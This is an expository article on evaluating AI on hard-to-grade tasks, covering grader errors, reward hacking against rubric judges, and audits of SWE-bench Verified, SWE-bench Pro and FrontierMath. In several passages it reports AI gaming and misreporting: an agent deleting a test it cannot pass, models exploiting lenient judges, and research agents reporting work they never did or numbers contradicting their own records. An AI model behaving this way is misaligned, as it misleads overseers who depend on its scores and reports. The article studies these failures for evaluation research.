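# Evaluating AI on tasks without clear success criteria, and why detection lags behind capability

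## What makes a task hard to grade

AI evaluation means giving an AI system tasks and grading the results to learn its capabilities, such as repairing faulty software or answering graduate-level science questions. Evaluators usually measure a capability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can grade. Much valuable work is harder to grade, because the goal is partly unstated or because checking whether it has been met takes days of expert attention or months of waiting. Evaluators know less about how AI performs on that work, and they tend to find out later.

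Two jobs in one software project show the difference. Suppose the developers of Helm, an open-source tool for installing applications on clusters of computers, want to let a user's settings file hold several separate documents. One job is to change the code until a failing test passes. The other is to improve the documentation so that users can work with the new feature.

The test loads a file containing two documents and compares the resulting settings with the expected ones. The grader, meaning whatever decides whether an answer passes, only has to run this test and the older tests, so nobody needs to read the code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, works the same way. A solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*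 that checking code by reading it is tedious. Test cases make checking fast because somebody did the hard work in advance.

The documentation needs a far more elaborate grader. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 292 documentation tasks from open-source projects, including Helm. In 87 of the tasks, the right response is to leave the documentation alone, so the AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps) must first decide whether to write anything. Each of the other 205 tasks has a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking an answer. The rubrics average about 16 criteria, for a total of 3,273. For the Helm feature, separate criteria can check whether the page explains that Helm processes the documents in order, that later values take precedence, and that nested settings merge. A criterion such as "Explains multi-document values well" would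 be too broad to test. Grading by similarity to the human maintainers' page would not work either, because many different edits can serve the same reader.

AI models drafted these rubrics from research in each project, and a model from a different family audited them. On the 21 tasks where Liu and colleagues could compare the rubrics with project maintainers' own criteria, the rubrics covered about 89% of what the maintainers wanted, weighted by priority. The best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100 on the private part of the benchmark. Only 6.1% of submissions contained outright invention, but 45.5% left the reader unable to finish the task. Such pages look fine at a glance, so a hurried reviewer could easily approve them.

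The failing test is a checkable task, meaning that a grader can mark the result quickly, cheaply and with little dispute. The documentation is a fuzzy task, which is hard to grade because its goal is unclear, or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. The essay *benchmarking real work* stresses that fuzziness comes in degrees. The DoGBench rubrics reduced it at considerable expense. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) sets a strict standard for checkable tasks, drawing on work for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that agents do through a computer's command line. Each task needs a program that is almost certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions. If two experts each wrote a checking program from the task description, an answer that passed one should pass the other. Bercovich would reject a task like "make this game more fun" under this standard.

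### Graders and their mistakes

Evaluators judge a grader against ground truth, the verdict or answer they treat as correct. For the Helm test, ground truth is the expected settings. For a school essay, it is usually somebody's opinion. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) used the combined marks of two or three experts. So on fuzzy tasks the ground truth can itself be wrong, or at least open to argument.

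A false fail occurs when a grader rejects acceptable work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce research results, the grader marked "96.12" as wrong because the answer key said "96.124991…", according to Anthropic. A false pass occurs when a grader accepts unacceptable work. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) tested a dummy "model" that replied to every instruction with the same meaningless string. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. IFEval mostly checks formatting rules such as length and letter frequency, and a meaningless string satisfies some of them. The benchmark therefore has a construct validity problem, where construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

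Graders come in three kinds: programs, AI judges (language models that mark answers) and human experts.

| Grader | Cost and speed | Consistency | Characteristic weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Very cheap once written; often seconds | Same answer, same mark, if the test environment is stable | Rejects valid answers that its author did not foresee |
| AI judge | Dearer than a program, far cheaper than a person | Marks can change between runs | Needs checking against human marks |
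| Human expert | Expensive and slow | Experts differ from one another | Too scarce for thousands of answers |

AI judges are far cheaper and faster than human ones. Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants mark 47 school essays each, which took about five hours. An AI judge with a single rubric was at least as accurate and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. The cost and time figure is a rough estimate from a small pilot with older models. The human markers were also not experts, who would have cost more and might have marked better.

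Programs are clearly the most consistent graders. Zhou and Shbita report that scores on one benchmark moved by up to 2% when the same AI judge marked the same outputs again with different random seeds. Human experts assessing complex work agreed with each other 71% of the time, according to a second-hand account in *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*. Evaluators often combine different kinds of grader. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, advises checking automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automated marking can steer evaluators towards abilities that machines can easily score.

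### Where fuzziness comes from

The remedy for a fuzzy task depends on what makes it fuzzy.

Some tasks are hard to grade because the goal is unclear. "Make this game more fun", for example, does not specify for whom. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) separates ambiguous instructions, which lack the information to settle on one reading, from vague ones, which do not indicate where to draw a line. In its example, raters decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may recognise a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch rater may think of a slur from the Second World War. Telling raters who is talking to whom removes most of the difficulty in this case.

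However, adding information can make a task too easy. Bercovich complains of tasks that turn out to be trivial once they are properly specified. Working out what readers need to know is a large part of writing documentation, and an assignment that listed the three facts about Helm's settings files would remove that part of the work. Liu and colleagues instead put the detail in the rubric, which the agent cannot see. This is fair only if the agent can work out the requirements from the material it has, so they drew the criteria from the code change and the existing project.

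Experts may also disagree when they have all the context they could want. Anthropic gives the example of whether a research report is "comprehensive". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally distinguishes three kinds of task. A task is fully verifiable if the input X leaves no uncertainty about the correct output Y, written H(Y|X) = 0, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A task is "ideally verifiable" if some missing context would remove the uncertainty. It is unverifiable if disagreement remains even with that context, in which case careful graders still give the same answer different marks.

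For tasks of this last sort, evaluators can accept more than one right answer. Guerdan and colleagues define a valid response set as every response that is correct under at least one reasonable reading. A model's true performance is the probability that its response falls in that set. Conventional scoring measures the probability that the response matches one recorded answer, which cannot be higher than true performance if the recorded answer is valid. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have two valid answers, and a model always gives a valid one. If it picks the unrecorded answer on half of those 20, it scores 90 instead of 100. In their simulation, the shortfall grew with the share of such questions. Their framework covers only questions with a fixed list of options. Nobody can list every valid report or design, so for those tasks evaluators have to make do with several raters and a record of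 how much they differ.

A third difficulty is time. Experts would agree about the result if they spent long enough on it, but they rarely can. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei notes. An answer key prepared in advance makes checking faster, as does an AI judge that handles the clear cases while people concentrate on the doubtful ones. *benchmarking real work* suggests that all the grading a task ever receives should cost about as much as having a person do the task once. If one grading takes 5% as long as the work, this budget covers about twenty gradings.

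Some tasks are hard to grade because the ground truth does not exist yet. Wei's example is a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which is easy to propose but would take years to verify. Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. An engineer commenting on *benchmarking real work* wanted to know whether a code change would lead to an emergency call at two in the morning, which no test on the day of delivery can settle. Evaluators can keep the work and return to it after six months, or ask for predictions that will prove true or false by a known date. Waiting adds to the detection lag, the delay between a system gaining an ability (or starting to fail in some way) and evaluators establishing that it has. By the time the result is in, the developer may have replaced the model, and other causes will also have affected the outcome. For example, a sound strategy can fail because the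 market fell. For some work, such as a proposed research programme, experts may still disagree years later.

Finally, some work is easy to judge only for the person who did it. An engineer who has spent a week reorganising a program knows which awkward cases mattered and which shortcuts would cause trouble, and an outsider would need days to learn this. *benchmarking real work* proposes using that knowledge while it is fresh. The engineer saves a copy of the project and a rough statement of intent before starting, does the work, and then judges an AI agent's attempt at the same job. The essay guesses, without measurements, that judging will take less than 5% of the time the task took. The verdict may also be biased, since people tend to prefer their own solution. Bercovich describes the same fault in automated checkers, which often reject correct answers if they were built backwards from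 a different one.

A remedy that suits one of these problems can be useless or harmful for another. If more raters are hired for the Cheesehead question, the result will still depend mostly on how many of them are Dutch. Waiting six months does not clarify what "fun" means. A detailed rubric for a business strategy may make grading look reliable by getting every grader to agree today on criteria that have little to do with whether the strategy will work.

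### Missed abilities and missed failures

A score can be too low because the test fails to bring out an ability the model has, or too high because the grader misses a failure.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, budget and training that evaluators use to get the best performance a model is capable of. Budget alone can matter a great deal. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising agents' budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. No model completed one simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do it.

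Extra computing may help less on fuzzy tasks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget, and AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a plateau may mean either that more computing doesn't help with the task or that the test procedure prevents the model from using it.

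A score of zero is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly, taken from the production record of a new version of that benchmark. Of these, 78 were judged valid and 47 needed repair, exclusion or an "unresolved" label. Most of these zeros were therefore probably real failures, contrary to Anthropic's rule of thumb, but more than a third could not count as evidence of inability.

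False passes are harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to investigate a success. One way to find them is to grade the same work twice. METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation, scored agents' work on 18 real software issues both with tests and by manual review. Some false passes come from reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. For example, an agent might delete a test it cannot pass.

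The two kinds of grading error can distort the reported pass rate even when they are equally common. Let p be the true share of acceptable answers, f the rate at which the grader fails acceptable work, and g the rate at which it passes unacceptable work. The reported pass rate is then p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g. Suppose f and g are both 10%. A weak system with a true rate of 10% gets a reported rate of 18%, and half of its passes are false. A strong system with a true rate of 90% gets 82%. The reported rate is too high for the weak system and too low for the strong one, so progress from one to the other looks like 64 percentage points instead of 80.

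A pass/fail grader can hide progress even if it makes no mistakes. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes researchers who ask each new model for experiment designs and find each time that the designs aren't good enough to use. Each model may have come closer to a usable design than the last, even if every verdict was correct. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, which would show such gains, but only if someone can define partial success in designing an experiment.

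## Why checkable tasks dominate training and testing

A grader that is practical for testing a model is usually practical for training one. Wei's theory of AI progress builds on this link and on the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. By contrast, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

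Reinforcement learning favors checkable tasks because it requires many grades quickly. In this training method, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In a small experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), each training run had 60 rounds of 1,024 answers, for a total of 61,440 grades in about three hours. A person who spent ten minutes on each answer would need more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

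Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for this kind of training. The two Helm jobs meet them to different degrees.

| Wei's condition | The failing test | The documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | The expected settings are fixed | Maintainers and readers can differ |
| Checking takes seconds | The test runs by itself | Somebody has to read the page with care |
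| Many solutions can go through at once | Copies of the test run side by side | Possible with AI judges, not with experts |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes, if the tests cover the cases that matter | Depends on the rubric and on whoever applies it |
| Solutions can be ranked | One test only passes or fails | Some 16 criteria allow partial credit |

Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. Most fail the fifth because they mark each answer right or wrong, though averaging over many questions gives a graded score.

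Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the ones that score best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Someone posing that problem only wants a better answer to it, so it doesn't matter whether the system gets better at anything else. A company that wants its documentation written, however, needs skill that transfers to future features.

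Ease of checking is not enough for models to do well at a task. Staff at the research group Epoch AI laid out and labelled the parts of some IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. Anyone with the manual can mark the answers, yet top models scored only around 40%, according to Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks*. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The gain from a technique is measurable, but the best agents achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. That result still fits Wei's conditions, because testing each idea requires an experiment that takes longer than a few seconds.

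OpenAI's figures for its own research agents fit the law less well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Yet inference code looks easier to test by program than monitoring does. The coding tasks may have been harder, and Wei offers no way to predict how long AI will take to solve a hard but checkable task, apart from a guess of "the next few years".

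### What benchmarks leave out

Rowan Huang argued in May 2026 that the cost of grading also biases tests. Few fuzzy tasks get into benchmarks because they are expensive to grade, but Huang thinks they make up a larger share of real long software projects than of benchmarks.

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, the second part of Huang's argument, applies this to the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Evaluators estimate it by testing the model on tasks of many lengths. Huang thinks that fuzziness probably adds difficulty beyond a task's length, in which case a sample of mostly clean tasks gives a time horizon that is too long. If length captured all of a task's difficulty, clean and fuzzy two-hour tasks would have the same success rate, and evaluators could safely pick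 whichever was easier to grade. As a warning, the essay cites SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs labelled with what the client paid. Price turned out to have little to do with difficulty, though it had seemed a reasonable guide.

Leaving out fuzzy tasks would do no harm if models were equally good at them. Huang's only direct evidence that they aren't was an impression that models do worse when people grade the work by hand. The stronger reason to expect a difference is that developers and evaluators choose tasks by the same criterion. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for reinforcement learning. Even if evaluators keep their test questions secret, a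 high score reveals little about other kinds of work when the training tasks closely resemble the test.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens to benchmarks even when nobody cheats. A developer who wants a better coding model will train it on software issues that come with tests, because those are available in bulk, and the model will improve most on the kind of issue that coding benchmarks contain.

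A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting bias can be. Suppose 40% of the work in an occupation is checkable, and a model succeeds on 80% of that work and 30% of the rest. A benchmark of checkable tasks gives a score of 80%, but the average over all the work is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. An evaluator who knew only the benchmark score and the 40% share could conclude only that the average was between 32% and 92%, since success on the untested work could be anywhere from zero to 100%. If a new model succeeds on 95% of the checkable work and does no better on the rest, the benchmark score rises by 15 percentage points, while the true average rises by 6.

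Adding more benchmarks of the same kind does little to narrow that range. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* warns that benchmarks share selection effects, so twenty that show the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent observations.

Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. A person could easily solve it for the agent, but nobody can stand by for hundreds of benchmark tasks. Evaluators running that many tasks also can't give each one the budget that a single long project would get. Because faults like these lower scores while the selection effect raises them, the net error for a particular benchmark has to be measured.

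### What a lenient grader does to a score

The obvious remedy is to put fuzzy tasks into the benchmark and accept an imperfect grader, usually an AI judge. How well this works depends on the grader's errors. The earlier formula for the reported pass rate is easier to use here with t for the chance that acceptable work passes and f now standing for the false-pass rate. With p still the true share of acceptable work, the score q is:

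q = tp + f(1 − p)

If a judge passes 95% of acceptable work and 40% of unacceptable work, the model that succeeds on 30% of fuzzy tasks will score 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.565, or 56.5%. About half of those passes go to unacceptable work. Adding these tasks to the benchmark in their true proportion lowers the overall score from 80% to about 66%. The true average is 50%, so the judge's leniency cancels more than half of the correction.

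Solving the equation for p gives p = (q − f) / (t − f). With t still at 0.95, a score of 56.5% means a true rate of about 14% if f is 0.5, and about 49% if f is 0.2. You can't tell from the score which is right, so someone has to measure f, as METR did for code with its manual reviews.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a calibration set for AI judges, a sample of answers that both people and the judge mark. It shows that the raw score is too high whenever the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − t). For the lenient judge above, that threshold is 89%, so the raw score would be too high for nearly every model anyone would want to test. In one of the paper's examples, with t at 0.9 and f at 0.3, about 200 human marks were enough to shrink the confidence interval to 10 percentage points. But the correction to the raw score divides by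 t − f, so it magnifies any error in the estimates, and a judge that barely distinguishes good work from bad needs far more human marks.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the items in each of 65,704 pairs, drawn from different reviewers, were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (t = 0.87) and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others (f = 0.03). The paper used these rates to correct its totals, assuming that they held for all the pairs.

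That assumption can fail badly when a judge marks answers from different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured t − f for AI judges on biology questions. The value is zero for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In biology, then, applying one set of error rates to both models could produce a confident verdict for the wrong one. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model beats its predecessor therefore needs fresh human marks for the new model, which adds cost and delay.

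### Does skill carry over?

The selection effect would matter less if training on checkable tasks made models just as good at fuzzy ones. Yin and colleagues tested this by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same method and number of prompts, varying only the prompts and the grader. One copy practised competition mathematics, and a program checked its final answers against the correct ones. Another practised open-ended chat requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its responses.

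| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, marked by program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, marked by reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The chat scores are win rates against another model's responses, as decided by an AI judge. Training on mathematics more than doubled the Arena-Hard score, so skill did carry over to chat, but the gain levelled off well short of what chat training achieved. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, did no better at chat than the copy trained only on mathematics.

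More surprisingly, the chat-trained copy almost matched the maths-trained one on MATH500 without being trained on any reference answers, possibly because a good reward model already scores sound reasoning above unsound reasoning. So verifier's law is too strong if it means that only training on checkable tasks improves performance on them.

The chat results need some caution because the reward model and the AI judge both approximate human preferences, so training on one could raise scores from the other without making the responses more useful. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained copy still won on Arena-Hard, but by about 8 points instead of 15. They also tested only single replies from small models. Writing a sound research plan is a very different task from writing a good chat reply, and skill at one may not transfer to the other at the same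 rate.

Huang suggests that long projects test some fuzzy skills even when a program can grade the result. An agent with an ambitious research goal has to decide what to try first and how to spend its budget. Training on such projects should therefore teach some judgement, but only judgement that affects the final score. A design choice that makes the software hard to maintain a year later doesn't lower that score.

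### Can AI judges supply the missing signal?

If no program can grade the work, developers can write a rubric and have an AI judge apply it during training. Researchers have observed Goodhart's law in this setting. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a cheap AI judge as the grader. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one that cost about 20 times as much both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

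The downward bend probably comes from the model finding shortcuts, since a constant bias in either judge would shift a curve without bending it. If a rubric includes the criterion "well-organized", for example, a model can satisfy it by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. In the formula, this means f rises during training. If p stays at 30% and f goes from 0.4 to 0.5, the score rises from 56.5% to 63.5% with no improvement in the work.

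In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit at each stage of training, and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. Typically the judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a criterion, or had credited the answer with a claim it never made. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

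A better judge thus helps a great deal, but it can't make up for what the rubric omits. Even after training with the strong judge, AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those that didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Yang and colleagues tried a simple remedy, ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that no shortcut would work every time. In science, ignoring about half of them reduced the fall from the peak, but only from 21.5 points to 16.4.

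Both teams used stronger AI models as their best approximation to the truth. This is reasonable for medical questions, where such models agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with one another, but it may not be for research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. The test used only pairs on which researchers had strong opinions, so models would probably do worse on less clear-cut pairs. A developer who trained a model on such verdicts would reward many poor proposals.

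Better agreement with people would not show that an AI judge is reliable either. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An AI judge that learned from human verdicts could reproduce the flaw and still score very highly for agreement. They argue that agents doing safety research could in this way produce convincing but badly misleading assessments, even without intending to deceive.

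### The "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their concern is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automates AI research. Most evaluations of progress towards it use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on those tasks. As evidence of weaker performance on open-ended tasks, they cite an experiment in which frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

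*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found a similarly wide gap. Scientists at US national laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed conditions that an acceptable follow-up had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check rejected 114 of them, most often because the agent reported work it had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

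These results show that the gap is wide, but not whether it is growing. Finding that out would require giving successive models the same fuzzy tasks, grading them all to the same standard, and comparing the trend with the one on checkable tasks. Once scores on checkable tasks approach 100%, a gap in percentage points has little room to widen, so showing that it is growing would require another measure, such as the length of task a model can handle.

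The best case against the claim comes from *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*. Its author asked 12 models from three years of releases to reproduce a known AI safety experiment and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. The counts showed steady progress that a pass/fail mark would have hidden. More radically, the essay argues that a task may look impossible to verify only because the attempts are so bad. The earliest models' code was so far from correct that a checking program would have found almost no difference between attempts. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones, which is what training needs. Some of today's fuzzy research tasks might become checkable in the same way.

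This is possible, but the example is a favourable case. The experiment already existed in a published paper, so the author could list what a correct version required. A new research question has no such list, and experts may disagree about what should go on one. Still, Welleck's scientists wrote down some necessary conditions for problems that nobody had solved, so tasks like these can evidently be made at least partly checkable.

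Narayanan, a proponent of the claim, has written that the limits of agents in open-ended research "could be overcome in the near future". Narayanan also expects that people will hand over to AI whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task, and keep the work in between that is hard to formalise. If so, the gap could seem permanent even while AI improved at every kind of work, because each task that people learned to specify would leave the open-ended category and only the hardest would remain. To measure the gap fairly, evaluators would have to choose a set of open-ended tasks now and keep using it even after some of the tasks had become easy to check.

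## Audits of existing benchmarks

A benchmark is useful for measuring progress only if its tasks and graders work, whether or not the tasks are open-ended. Several teams have audited benchmarks to check whether their tasks and graders work.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. 29 experts read these papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each one's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. Two experts coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

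About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to test. The experts considered 48% of those definitions contested, often because they concerned concepts such as "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.

The review also confirms that checkable tasks dominate. About 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, compared with 17% for AI judges and 13% for human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 27% relied at least partly on material that was easy to get, which can bias the result. For example, problems from a maths exam that bans calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so they don't test how well a model handles larger ones. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so some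 of the differences they report may be noise.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the ability being tested, avoid testing other skills along with it, choose representative tasks, explain any reuse of older datasets, check for leaked answers, compare models statistically, study the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what it should. As an example, they apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They consider it generally valid for school maths, but its authors did no error analysis. Models also do much worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals.

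A review of papers depends on what their authors chose to report. How clearly a paper describes its benchmark may not reflect how well the benchmark works in practice or whether its answers are correct. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Finding faulty tasks requires examining them one at a time.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

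The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the original solution that a correct fix could omit. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for features the problem description never mentioned.

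One narrow test concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show "a : String" for a variable marked as text. An AI model taking the benchmark receives this complaint and the project's code, but not the tests. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original developer wrote for the fix and that the complaint doesn't mention. If a model fixes the diagrams with a function called `read_hint` instead, the import fails and Python stops with an error before the tests check any diagram. The grader then records a failure, even though the fix would have satisfied the user.

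One problem, taken from the mathematics library SymPy, has tests that check more than its description asks for. SymPy's developers fixed three bugs in a single change, but the description covers only one. Models often fix that bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of all 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, as reported on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The audit was also good at finding false fails but poor at finding false passes, because nobody re-examined the problems that o3 reliably passed.

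Models do pass some faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The 82 faulty problems therefore may not cap scores at 83.6%, a limit that would leave a model at 80.9% only 2.7 points to gain.

The likely explanation is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test problems or their solutions. SWE-bench problems come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data. In one problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

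To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem over 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the official solutions, a separate AI judge checked that it hadn't given too much away. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and in one case Gemini did so from the problem's identifier alone. The experiment shows that contamination affected all three developers' models, but it didn't measure how much this raised their scores.

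Contamination makes narrow tests even more misleading. A model that has seen the original fix can use the function name the tests expect, while one that hasn't may fail despite an equally good solution.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. By July 2026, OpenAI had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

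An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks.

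Most of the faults resemble those in the first audit. Overly strict tests cause false fails, as do prompts that leave out requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour. This time OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review did so in only 4.1%. AI reviewers seem to find weak tests harder to notice than unfair ones.

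The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers counted only 65.9% of the tasks as sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes were probably incomplete fixes, and others may have been lucky guesses at an unstated requirement. If results on the broken tasks are uninformative, the model's success rate on the sound ones could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

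An audit can show that a benchmark has faults without showing whether a particular score is too high or too low. It reveals even less about how useful the model is. Even a flawless version of SWE-bench would contain only problems that come with tests, and maintainers may reject code that passes those tests.

### Faults in other benchmarks

FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians, turned out to have even more errors. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, its developer, Epoch AI, knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. An AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a May 2026 notice on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch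 AI fixed 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

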